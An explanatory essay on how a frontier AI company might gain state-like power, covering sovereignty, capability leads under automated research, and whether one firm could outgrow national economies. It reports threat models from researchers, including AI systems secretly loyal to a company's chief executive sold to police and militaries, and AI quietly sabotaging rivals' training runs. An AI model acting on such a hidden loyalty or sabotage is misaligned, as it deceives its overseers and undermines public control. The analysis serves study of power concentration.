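# Scenarios in which a frontier AI company gains the power of a state

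## What it would mean for a company to hold a state's power

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general artificial intelligence (AI) systems of its time. Several published scenarios describe how one such company might gain the kind of power that only states hold today. In these scenarios, the company's systems outperform the best human experts, and the company uses them to outgrow, intimidate or quietly run its host state, meaning the state whose territory, law and armed force it depends on. In most scenarios this is the United States. The company needs a large lead over its rivals, an economic base, and either armed force or a hold over the people who command it. The government must also fail to act in time. The opposing view is that states would restrain, seize or absorb such a company before it gained that power.

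People who argue about technology companies disagree partly because they often use "a state's power" to mean quite different things.

### Sovereignty in law and in fact

The usual word for a state's power is sovereignty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines as "supreme authority within a territory". Authority is a right to command, not just the ability to make people do things, and it rests on a source of legitimacy that rulers and ruled both acknowledge, nowadays nearly always a body of law. Supreme means that no one ranks above the sovereign, whereas police chiefs and corporate executives give orders but also have superiors. Everyone who lives within the territory must obey. Sovereignty also means that other states recognize the sovereign and keep out of its affairs.

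The sociologist Max Weber, in *Politics as a Vocation*, defined a state as the community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in its territory. Private guards carry guns in many countries, but on Weber's account they have the right to do so only as far as the state permits. Law and taxation also depend on force. A state can bind people who never agreed to its laws and tax people who would rather keep their money, because it can ultimately use force against those who refuse. A company can also hold such powers. The British East India Company coined money, collected taxes, judged cases and had about 260,000 men under arms, as Gautam Mukunda recalls in ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026).

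The legal ruler of a state may not be its ruler in fact. An Encyclopedia.com entry, also titled *Sovereignty*, describes the internal side of sovereignty as the final power to determine who rules and how. A government can keep all its titles and ceremonies while a general, a party secretary or a foreign embassy holds that power. A de facto sovereign is a body that makes the final decisions and can enforce them, whether or not it is the legal ruler. In the terms of the Stanford definition, it has supremacy without the acknowledged right to command. A company could be in that position without a flag or recognition from other states, though it would operate more easily if they dealt with it.

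### Influence and the test of sovereignty

Large companies already have great influence. Mukunda points out that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind attended a G7 summit in 2026 and that the heads of government treated them like peers. He also says that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on a single congressional primary in New York. According to Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, US private investment in AI was over $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

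None of this amounts to sovereignty. The executives came to the summit because the politicians invited them, and the winner of the New York primary had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) starts from Weber's definition of power as the probability of carrying out one's will despite resistance. A company that gets its way because the government agrees with it, or has not noticed, has not shown that it could overcome resistance. A company is therefore a de facto sovereign only if it can defy its host state on a vital matter and prevail.

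States tolerate a good deal of defiance over fines and paperwork, so the test has to involve a matter on which the state cannot accept defeat: the conduct of a war, who holds office, the revenue it depends on, or control of a technology it regards as a danger to its survival. The state being defied also has to be the company's host state. Segal notes that AI firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. That would give a firm formidable leverage, but it would be acting under the protection of a stronger state. A victory in court does not count either, because a company that sues its government, as Anthropic did in 2026 over its dispute with the Pentagon, is asking one branch of the state to overrule another, and officials who comply are obeying the judge.

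A company that ran the government from behind the scenes would never need to defy it, because the government would never give an order the company disliked. A test of whether a company holds a state's power therefore has to cover what would happen if officials tried to act against the company. Outsiders can observe this only when somebody tries, and until then they may struggle to tell a government that cannot act from one that does not want to.

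Tsiporah Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* describes how, on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released three days earlier, for all foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It publicly disputed the government's reasons but complied. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions some weeks later, reportedly after Anthropic had agreed to stronger safeguards and to give the government access to future models before their release. By the test above, the company was plainly not sovereign. The episode is weaker evidence about a future company with far more capable systems, because such a company might have more to lose by complying and more means of refusing.

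### The technopolar thesis and its critics

Ian Bremmer, the founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that technology companies are already sovereign, at least in digital space. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (2021), a summary of his essay "The Technopolar Moment", he argues that these companies created digital space, own its infrastructure and write its rules, and that their algorithms shape what people see and believe there. Their power, he says, grows as more of life moves into that space, whereas earlier corporate giants still had to work in physical space and through governments. In *What is a technopolar world?*, Bremmer defines a technopolar world as one in which influence depends on control over data, servers and algorithms and no longer on territory or military might. He adds that the world has not fully arrived there. In Marketplace's *Forget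 the U.S. and China — Big Tech is the next world power* (2023), he was blunter about governments in the digital space: "They're not the sovereign actors. The technology companies are."

Bremmer's first example is what technology companies did after the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Without any instruction from the state, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used. In a later example, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, used its Starlink satellites to keep Ukraine online after Russia invaded in 2022. Musk then refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian naval forces. Bremmer writes in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that even the Pentagon could not change Musk's mind.

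Neither case meets the test. Nobody in authority had forbidden the platforms to remove Trump. Ukraine was not SpaceX's host state, and Bremmer reports no order from Washington that Musk disobeyed. The cases do show that private people now make the kinds of decisions governments used to make, where governments have left them room to do so.

Critics argue that companies have only as much room to act as states give them. In *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing* (2022), the political scientist Daniel Drezner reversed the old Marxist idea that the state depends structurally on capital, arguing that capital depends just as much on the state. He pointed to China's control over the sale of TikTok, which one company insider thought Beijing would sooner destroy than let go. He also cited US chip restrictions, which went ahead although they hurt Apple and Intel, and Musk's efforts to avoid angering any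 government he could not safely ignore. His further point, that Meta was having a terrible year on the stock market, proves little either way. *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (Boston Global Forum, 2021), drawn from a column by Stephen Walt of Harvard, notes that governments grant companies limited liability and legal personhood, and that Huawei lost its supply of chips because a government decided that it should. Walt also wrote that in an emergency people turn to the government and not to the head of Apple, but the Ukrainian case a few months later is evidence against this.

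Bremmer concedes much of this. In the same 2021 summary, he wrote that corporations are creations of the state, and that the servers, money and people behind cyberspace are all in territory that some state controls. He considers it a separate question whether states are able and willing to use the powers they have.

His thesis would still fail if it were narrowed to say that companies are sovereign only over digital space. Sovereignty can be limited to certain subjects. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, members of the European Union are sovereign over defence but not over trade policy. But even a limited sovereign has to be supreme within its limits, and a state that can order a company to switch off a model, or seize the building where the model runs, is still supreme over the digital part of its affairs, even if it has mostly refrained from using that power.

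That restraint may be important, however. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that states and AI companies hold different kinds of power. States control markets and strategic inputs, while a few firms decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. To show how contingent state power can be, he cites the controls that the Biden administration placed on certain model weights (the trained numbers that make up an AI system) in January 2025. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. A company does not have to defeat a state that chooses not to use its powers. On the whole, the critics have the stronger argument about sovereignty as it stands, but their argument shows that companies hold their power by the state's permission, which matters only if the state could still withdraw it.

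### Four possible outcomes

By 2025 Bremmer had changed his view. He wrote that governments had reasserted themselves through export bans and industrial policy, and that some technology leaders who once hoped to escape the state were now trying to capture it. His explanation was that AI and other frontier technologies cannot grow to scale without state support, which is similar to Drezner's earlier argument. Four outcomes of the contest between company and state cover most of what the scenarios describe, and not all of them are a win for one side.

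The company may replace the state. It then governs in its own name, and the old government dissolves or carries on as a body that nobody needs to obey.

A company may instead rule through a captured state, whose offices and laws remain in place while the company decides what they do. Singh and Reuel cite a 2023 study in which Coroado judged that big technology companies are unlikely to replace states but may become rich enough to capture, subdue or at times ignore them.

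AI companies and the national security state may also fuse, merging their interests, staff and decisions in a lasting way. Bremmer calls this danger a "hybrid Leviathan", in which public institutions serve the goals of a narrow technological elite.

The state may instead constrain the company. The mildest means is ordinary regulation. Soft nationalization goes further, with the state controlling the company through contracts, orders, licences and oversight without changing who owns it. In a full nationalization, the state takes ownership or complete control. China falls somewhere in this range. According to Segal, there is little question that the Communist Party is in command of the country's technology firms, even where their interests differ from the Party's.

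A company passes the test of sovereignty if it replaces or captures its state, but not if the state still constrains it. If company and state fuse, the test gives no clear answer, because they no longer have separate wills that could conflict. One outcome can also gradually become another. Singh and Reuel stress that states and AI firms strengthen and weaken each other at the same time. For example, a government may sue a company for breaking competition law while giving it priority for chips and electricity to stay ahead of a rival power. Over some years, such help could make the company too powerful for the state to restrain.

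### The AI concepts behind the scenarios

Anthropic switched off its models when the government told it to. A great deal would have to change before a later company could refuse, and in the scenarios the change is superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in the fields that matter for power, such as research, strategy, persuasion and cyber operations. Segal uses a stronger term, superintelligence, for a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields. He thinks a laboratory that had it could launch cyberattacks, wield political influence or devise new weapons to seize power. He reports that many leaders of the AI laboratories think it could arrive within three to five years; other researchers are more sceptical.

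The optimists' forecast relies on scaling laws, the observation that AI models improve at predictable rates as developers increase their size, data and compute. Compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems, is the most physical part of the business and so the easiest for a state to find and control. According to Segal, the US had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China was second with 15 per cent.

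An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems make AI research progress far faster than before. Progress now depends heavily on how quickly human researchers can think of and test ideas. If AI systems took over most of that work, each better system would help produce its successor sooner, and the successor would be better at AI research. This matters for politics because it would make a capability lead more important. A capability lead is how far one developer's best system is ahead of the next developer's, in time or in measured ability. A lead of a few months matters much more when those months bring progress that used to take years.

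Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable systems. A mild and openly announced version has already occurred. Fried reports that in April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. In the dangerous version, only the company's leaders can use such a system, and nobody outside the company, including the government, has anything comparable.

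A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its stated purpose. For example, a government might buy an AI system to guard its networks and draft its orders. The system might do this faithfully for years, then act in a crisis for the chief executive of the company that built it. Weber's monopoly on force depends on soldiers and police who carry out the state's orders. Where machines do part of that work, the monopoly also depends on the machines' loyalty, which the state may be unable to check.

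### The leading companies in late 2026

All this might apply to only a few companies. In July 2026 Fried named four that she regards as strategic institutions and no longer simply technology firms: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and SpaceXAI, one of Musk's companies. Segal lists the same companies, except SpaceXAI, as the largest engines of AI innovation.

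Frontier AI companies do not all have the same relationship with the state. Google can fund AI from its enormous older business. OpenAI and Anthropic were both expected to go public, which Fried takes as a sign that financing computing infrastructure is now the decisive problem. Musk's companies also control the satellites that Ukraine came to rely on.

Fried quotes an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that at least seven Chinese developers make systems with formidable capabilities. She reports that a model from one of them, Z.ai, comes close to the leading American models on several tests of coding and independent work. Many of these systems have open weights, so anyone can download and run them, which makes it harder for any company to keep exclusive access.

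The terms of the state's permission were still unsettled for the American companies. Fried reads an executive order of June 2, 2026 as requiring them to give the federal government access to their newest models before release. Chesterman, writing later in the year, describes the administration's pre-release scrutiny of frontier models as voluntary.

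## How a short lead could become sole control of superhuman AI

Several companies now sell models of nearly equal ability. No company could use its model to overpower a state, because its rivals and the state's own agencies have access to models about as good. The scenarios therefore need an event that ends this near-equality, and in most of them it is an intelligence explosion, in which automated research turns a lead of a few months into one that nobody else can close.

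### Why automated research would speed up progress

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases its forecast on how fast human and AI research labour grow. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The amount of work AI systems can do grows much faster because several improvements multiply one another. Since 2010, developers have increased the computation used in their most notable training runs about 4.5-fold a year. Each year, better algorithms have also cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third of what it was the year before. Anthropic informally estimates that refinements after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, add another factor of three a year. Together, these gains improve the best models about as much as increasing training computation more than thirtyfold a year would.

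While AI systems do only a small part of the research, rapid growth in their work barely changes the total amount of research done. Once their work rivals that of human researchers, the total grows almost as fast as the AI part. On this basis, the paper forecasts a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. It expects the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive.

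AI research is a branch of computer science, but researchers have to test their ideas on real chips. Most of the compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho for Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress. Adding researchers, human or artificial, does not make those chips run faster. If experiments that nobody can shorten take up a quarter of a project's time, the project would finish only four times sooner even if AI did everything else instantly. A tenfold speed-up would be possible only if those experiments took up no more than a tenth of the original time. Good researchers need fewer experiments because they choose them well, so that share might shrink, but a forecast of the speed-up that counts only labour is probably too high.

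### Relying on the leader's AI for protection

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, an essay on Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra explains how such a speed-up could change the balance of power between companies and governments. She argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Developers already need it to find and fix software flaws as fast as AI can discover them. Auditors may need it against automated fraud, readers against automated propaganda, and police against drones that can hunt a person down. Eventually, every country's military would depend on AI for protection from everyone else's AI.

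A government can tolerate this dependence while several suppliers sell comparable systems, since it can have one company's model check another's work. Cotra regards ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable today, and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She worries about what happens once AI systems are as good as people at AI research. If progress then becomes very fast, a lead of a few months would mean a much larger difference in ability. She sees a good chance that a company slightly ahead at that point would quickly develop superhuman AI far more powerful than anything its competitors had. Ordinary institutions and other companies' systems might then be useless against it, and she writes that "we might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude."

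The company could exploit this position by selling the police and the military an AI secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. Cotra compares this to a government run by foreign double agents. The company could also keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons. Cotra argues that both dangers depend on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. She is wary of the obvious remedy, keeping several companies level, because a close race leaves developers less time to make their systems safe. She would rather require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law.

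There is already good evidence that defenders need AI. On October 29, 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, added a report on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The researchers gave the model Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and it turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender who takes weeks to distribute a fix is exposed to anyone who can download such a model.

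Defenders do not necessarily need the most capable AI, because they have advantages that an attacker lacks. They own the source code, can disconnect a network, and can often check a repair more easily than an attacker can find the flaw. A government with the second-best model may therefore be safe from the best one when the two are close in capability. Cotra's conclusion requires a gap so large that these advantages no longer help.

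### A three-month lead at ten times the speed

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how large the gap could become. It combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. In a table Epoch AI published in 2026, the first version of GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and its later analysis puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024. At 14.5 points a year, the midpoint of those estimates, a three-month lead would be about 3.6 points.

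Now suppose the leading company automates its research and progresses ten times as fast, while the follower continues at the old pace and needs three months to reach the level at which the leader automated. In those three months the leader gains about 36 points. That is one and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and would have taken two and a half years at the old pace.

The final gap is smaller if the follower also speeds up. If the follower's average pace over the three months is *m* times its old one, the gap is 3.6 × (1 + 10 − *m*) points, which is the original lead plus the leader's gain on the follower over that time.

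| Follower's average pace over the three months | Gap at the end, in index points | The same gap as progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 36 | 2.5 years |
| 5 times as fast | 22 | 1.5 years |
| 8 times as fast | 11 | 9 months |
| 10 times as fast | 3.6 | 3 months |

A follower might speed up early because it can buy the leader's model, or because its own is nearly good enough to do the same research. If it has to reach the leader's take-off level by itself, it starts speeding up three months after the leader. Both companies then improve at the same rate, so the gap in capability stays at 36 points, but the follower is still only three months behind. When the leader's progress levels off because it has run out of easy improvements or chips, the follower reaches the same level three months later. On these assumptions, acceleration alone gives the leader great but temporary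 superiority.

The example also depends on how companies train models. Ho uses three months as a plausible length for a large training run. If runs still took that long, the leader would finish only one new model in the period. A tenfold pace would therefore require much shorter runs or large improvements to an existing model.

Index points also don't measure power. If one company had owned GPT-5 while everyone else had only GPT-4, it would have made a lot of money, but it could not have defied the United States. A 36-point gain would matter politically if it took the leader from the level of human experts to far above it while everyone else stayed near expert level. The index does not show where on its scale that would happen.

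### How large leads are now

Leads held by a single model are short. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 different models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

Companies keep the lead longer than their models do, because a model sometimes loses first place to its successor. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 overtook it, so the company led for 194 days in a row. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times that the record passed from one laboratory to another, or roughly once every three months since Claude 3 Opus.

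Some of these changes mean little. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, each with an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score as Claude Fable 5.1 on a separate index, although Astra cost about 40 per cent as much per task. A three-month lead at the top is near the upper end of what the data support, and OpenAI and Anthropic were practically level for much of 2026.

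Developers of open-weight models are further behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. In October 2025 the lag had been about three months. At a steady pace of 14.5 points a year, an 8-point gain would take more than six months, rather than four. The two measures can differ because scores jump when companies release new models.

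The gap is also larger than the overall average in some fields that matter for power. On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If the general index rose at ten times its present pace, a six-month lag would equal about 73 points. Chinese models, whose developers are backed by a powerful state, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (range: four to 14), according to Epoch AI.

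All these figures measure a lead from the date a model was released. A company that has finished a better model and is testing it or using it privately has a longer lead than the figures show, unless its rivals are doing the same.

### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

If AI systems were already making AI research much faster, capability scores should be rising at an increasing rate. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on the index did speed up once, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. The length of task that AI agents can complete, as measured by the research organization METR, also began to grow about 40 per cent faster in October 2024. Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures, including these two and a composite of mathematics tests.

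But the timing suggests another cause. Developers were then introducing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. Epoch AI describes the best score as rising in a straight line since September 2024. A new method that raised the pace once would produce that pattern, whereas a feedback loop strong enough to matter would keep raising the pace.

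Two results from 2026 are harder to dismiss. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, headed *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes how the company looked for acceleration in its own version of the index. Anthropic split the trend at an earlier model and divided the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 would mean the pace had doubled. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on which model marked the split. At those rates, three months of progress would add about 7 to 16 points. Most of the tests were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and a steeper slope does not show whether AI or human researchers produced it.

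The other result is the best score itself, which Globaia put at 174 in November 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the best score rose by about 19 points a year and is now about six points higher than it would have been at 14 points a year. Progress could be starting to speed up. This could also be one unusually good model, since the uncertainty around a single score is larger than six points.

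In April 2026, Ho thought that frontier companies' gains from using AI in their own research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. The scores since then are compatible with his view. Even at 19 points a year, three months of progress amounts to less than five points, so nobody has yet observed gaps close to those forecast in the worked example.

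### What could widen a lead

A company can widen its lead by keeping its best model to itself. Ho points out that rivals cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot use. This is true even when the company restricts access for safety, as with Mythos Preview. In the worked example, withholding the model makes it more likely that the follower's pace stays unchanged. The leader loses sales by doing this, and during an ordinary period of competition its customers would move to companies that were still selling. But if the model's main use were to produce a better model within weeks, the company might decide that the lead was worth the lost sales.

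The leading company can also outspend its rivals on compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI's advantage over them was even larger. Ho doubts that clever methods can make up for a tenfold shortage. He adds that a company with more chips can also run more AI researchers, so its lead could grow even if its share of the world's compute did not. A shortage of compute would also help the leading company, because a company that reserves data centres early leaves less for everyone else. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for the output of AI models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

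Compute better explains the gap between the leading American companies and their Chinese followers than how one American company would leave the others behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all afford enormous amounts of compute, so one of them would have to secure far more than the other two or make far better use of it.

### What could close a lead

Ideas spread between companies because researchers talk, change employers and infer from public hints how a rival's system works. Knowing that something can be done is also often enough to make competitors try it. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less training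 compute.

Imitation of this kind is fast enough today, but at ten times the present pace the leader would gain about 85 points in seven months. Followers with capable AI researchers of their own would presumably copy faster too, but they would still have to train a new model after learning the secret.

Followers can save some of that work by distillation, which here means training a model on text that a stronger model has written. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, the smaller model scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics test, against 97.3 for R1. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, it scored 62.1 per cent against 71.5. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8 per cent on the same test. Ho estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

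Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude, and Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that American AI companies want the government to regulate distillation. If the government does so, it will protect their lead over foreign rivals, which is part of the lead a company would need to defy the government.

Stealing the model's weights would be faster than imitating it, because the thief would have the leader's system at once. Running it on the same scale would still take a great many chips. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects excluded countries to consider stealing weights, and even military strikes, if one project seemed about to dominate the world. It adds that countries could threaten to withhold components essential for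 making chips until they got access to the model.

Suppliers could put a company under the same kind of pressure. A company that buys its chips from a firm that also supplies its competitors does not control its own pace of growth, and the supplier has commercial reasons to prefer several large customers to one. For this reason, Forethought counts concentration, meaning how far an intelligence explosion can run without outside help, as a condition for a decisive lead, along with speed and how long the rapid progress lasts.

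### Keeping the others out

A follower that keeps working would eventually catch up, so the leader can gain sole control only by stopping it. In a note, Forethought suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might use sabotage, persuasion or force to prevent others from building it. Forethought calls the result a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. It describes this as speculative, and considers a private company the least likely kind of project to achieve it, because the company's government starts with far more force.

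The leading company might be only a few months ahead. In an essay summarized in the July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, JS Denain and Anson Ho object that predictions about automated research often rest on the models' abilities alone, without serious study of how hard the predicted technologies are to build. Their objection applies strongly to anything that needs new factories, but less to sabotage by software. A company whose AI could enter a rival's network and quietly spoil its training runs would need no new hardware to keep its lead, and the rival might take some time to discover why its models had stopped improving.

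## Whether one company could outgrow a national economy

A company with sole control of superhuman AI would still own hardly any of the world's mines, power stations and factories. It could earn enormous sums by selling its services, but nearly everything it wanted to buy would belong to other people and lie in some state's territory. Some researchers have asked whether it could overcome this limit by growing, without attacking anyone. If its robots and factories built more robots and factories quickly enough, its output might exceed that of its host state, and later that of all countries combined.

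Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) is mostly about countries, but an appendix considers a single company. Davidson thinks a company is less likely to succeed than a country, though he still finds the idea "strikingly plausible". He describes the essay as speculative and leaves aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent the outcome.

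### Why the larger economy pulls away

Countries have lately doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. The United States has about eight times Britain's gross domestic product (GDP), the value a country produces in a year. If both grew at the same rate, it would still have about eight times Britain's GDP in a century.

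Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can take over both mental work and, with robots, physical work. Today an economy can invest in machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. With AGI, it could spend its output on chips and robots that do the workers' jobs, and their output would pay for more chips and robots. Growth could then become superexponential, meaning the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Open Philanthropy earlier described a similar loop, in which new ideas raise output, output pays for AI systems, and the systems produce more ideas. By its account, a loop of this kind made growth accelerate until about 1880 and then broke, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900.

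A simple equation covers both kinds of growth:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here Y is the size of the economy, *a* sets the general pace, and *b* measures how strongly size affects growth. Dividing both sides by Y gives the percentage growth rate, aY^b. When *b* is zero, every economy grows at rate *a*, and relative sizes never change. When *b* is above zero, the larger economy has the higher growth rate, so its relative lead increases.

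Davidson's charts use *b* = 1, so an economy that starts at size Y₀ has size Y₀/(1 − aY₀t) at time *t*. With *a* = 0.1, an economy that starts at size 2 initially grows by 20 per cent per unit of time, and one that starts at size 1 initially grows by 10 per cent.

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 4.9 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

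The formula makes the larger economy infinite at *t* = 5, which is impossible. Factories need energy, materials and land, and even a very good machine takes time to build another. As these resources run short, more output no longer speeds up growth, and *b* falls to zero or below. The equation then stops applying, so it can describe a period of acceleration but not how that period ends.

The smaller economy reaches size 2 at *t* = 5, so it follows the same path five units of time behind. In Davidson's example, two countries grow at 3 per cent a year, and the one whose economy is 50 per cent larger is about 14 years ahead. If both later speed up until they double every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, and the leader's economy becomes 128 times as large as the follower's. Once the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, the follower catches up.

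### What a country would need

Trade makes it harder for any single country to outgrow the rest of the world. If every country got AGI at once, the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the others, because they could trade among themselves and grow as one larger economy. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would first need more than half of world output. He thinks a lead in AI could get the United States past that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would go from 25 to about 73 per cent. The comparison is generous, because Britain must have started with no more than an eighth of world output, which left it much more room to expand.

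No country can make advanced chips alone. ASML in the Netherlands builds machines that chip factories need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. He thinks a country with more than half of world output might accept that loss if economies were doubling every year or even every week, because it would soon recover it.

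Davidson takes technological diffusion, the spread of inventions by sale, copying and theft, more seriously. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. American AI companies would also spread new technology, because their systems would earn most when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI instructs workers in German factories how to build robots. Those robots are in Germany, where they build the next generation. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that American companies wanted to make. A single company could decline to make such sales, so he expects diffusion to be less of a problem for a company.

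All of this depends on whether AGI would accelerate growth, and Davidson notes that most economists do not expect a large acceleration. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine counterarguments and found most of them unlikely to settle the matter, but concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was still unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate or how severe the physical bottlenecks would be. A company with a temporary lead, unlike a country, could not wait several years for a bottleneck to ease.

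### One company against $400 trillion

In Davidson's appendix, the company has already turned an early lead in automated research into a monopoly on frontier AI. It might keep the monopoly for months or years by lobbying for favourable rules, fighting antitrust cases and making the government dependent on its services. By then AI would do far more mental work than people, so the company would control almost all of the world's mental work.

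Production also needs physical capital, such as machines, buildings, vehicles and power plants. Davidson estimates the world's stock at $400 trillion, four times world GDP of about $100 trillion. The company could not buy half of that. Even spending $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, would hardly make a difference. He asks instead whether the company could buy a much smaller stock and use it to build more before a rival ended the monopoly. He assumes, generously by his own account, that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine more months. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $1 trillion × 2⁹, or $512 trillion.

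If the United States holds a quarter of the world's capital, the same as its share of world output, the company would need $100 trillion in capital to match it. Growing to that size from $1 trillion takes 6.6 doublings, compared with 8.6 to match the whole world.

| Doubling time of the company's capital | Time to reach $100 trillion (United States) | Time to reach $400 trillion (world) |
|---|---|---|
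| One month | 6.6 months | 8.6 months |
| Three months | 20 months | 26 months |
| One year | 6.6 years | 8.6 years |

Davidson himself estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that pace the $1 trillion would grow to about $1.7 trillion in nine months, and he would bet against the company.

Davidson later added that he had started counting too early. The company would need the rapid doubling only after a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms and not by more chips, had ended. By then it would have better AI and more experience with robots. In a later discussion he suggested a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital and robots that double monthly at first and then faster. At a steady monthly pace, $250 billion would become only $16 trillion in six months, or 4 per cent of the world's $400 trillion stock. To match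 that stock in six months, the capital would have to double every 17 days on average. Davidson still bet against the company, but thought its chances better than before.

In the equation above, whichever economy starts with the higher growth rate pulls away. That rate depends on *a* as well as on size, so a small company could overtake the world even though larger economies grow faster for the same *a*. With *b* = 1, a company with one four-hundredth of the world's capital needs an *a* more than 400 times everyone else's, which much better technology might provide. Once the rest of the world has the same technology, *a* is equal for everyone and only size matters. The company must therefore own more than half of the capital by then, or the others will outgrow it.

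### From software to factories that copy themselves

To get from software to physical capital, the company would spend its income on land, materials and existing factories, and its AI would show human workers how to convert them. The factories would make robots, which would take over the workers' jobs and then build mines, power stations and more factories.

In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect physical output to rise about tenfold within a few years while AI directs human workers. This figure combines a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling as more people take up manual work. Robots then replace the workers. *The industrial explosion* estimates that such a system could copy itself in about a year with present physical technology. Much faster doubling would probably require nanotechnology, machines that build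 things on a very small scale. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note and are not very confident in its methods.

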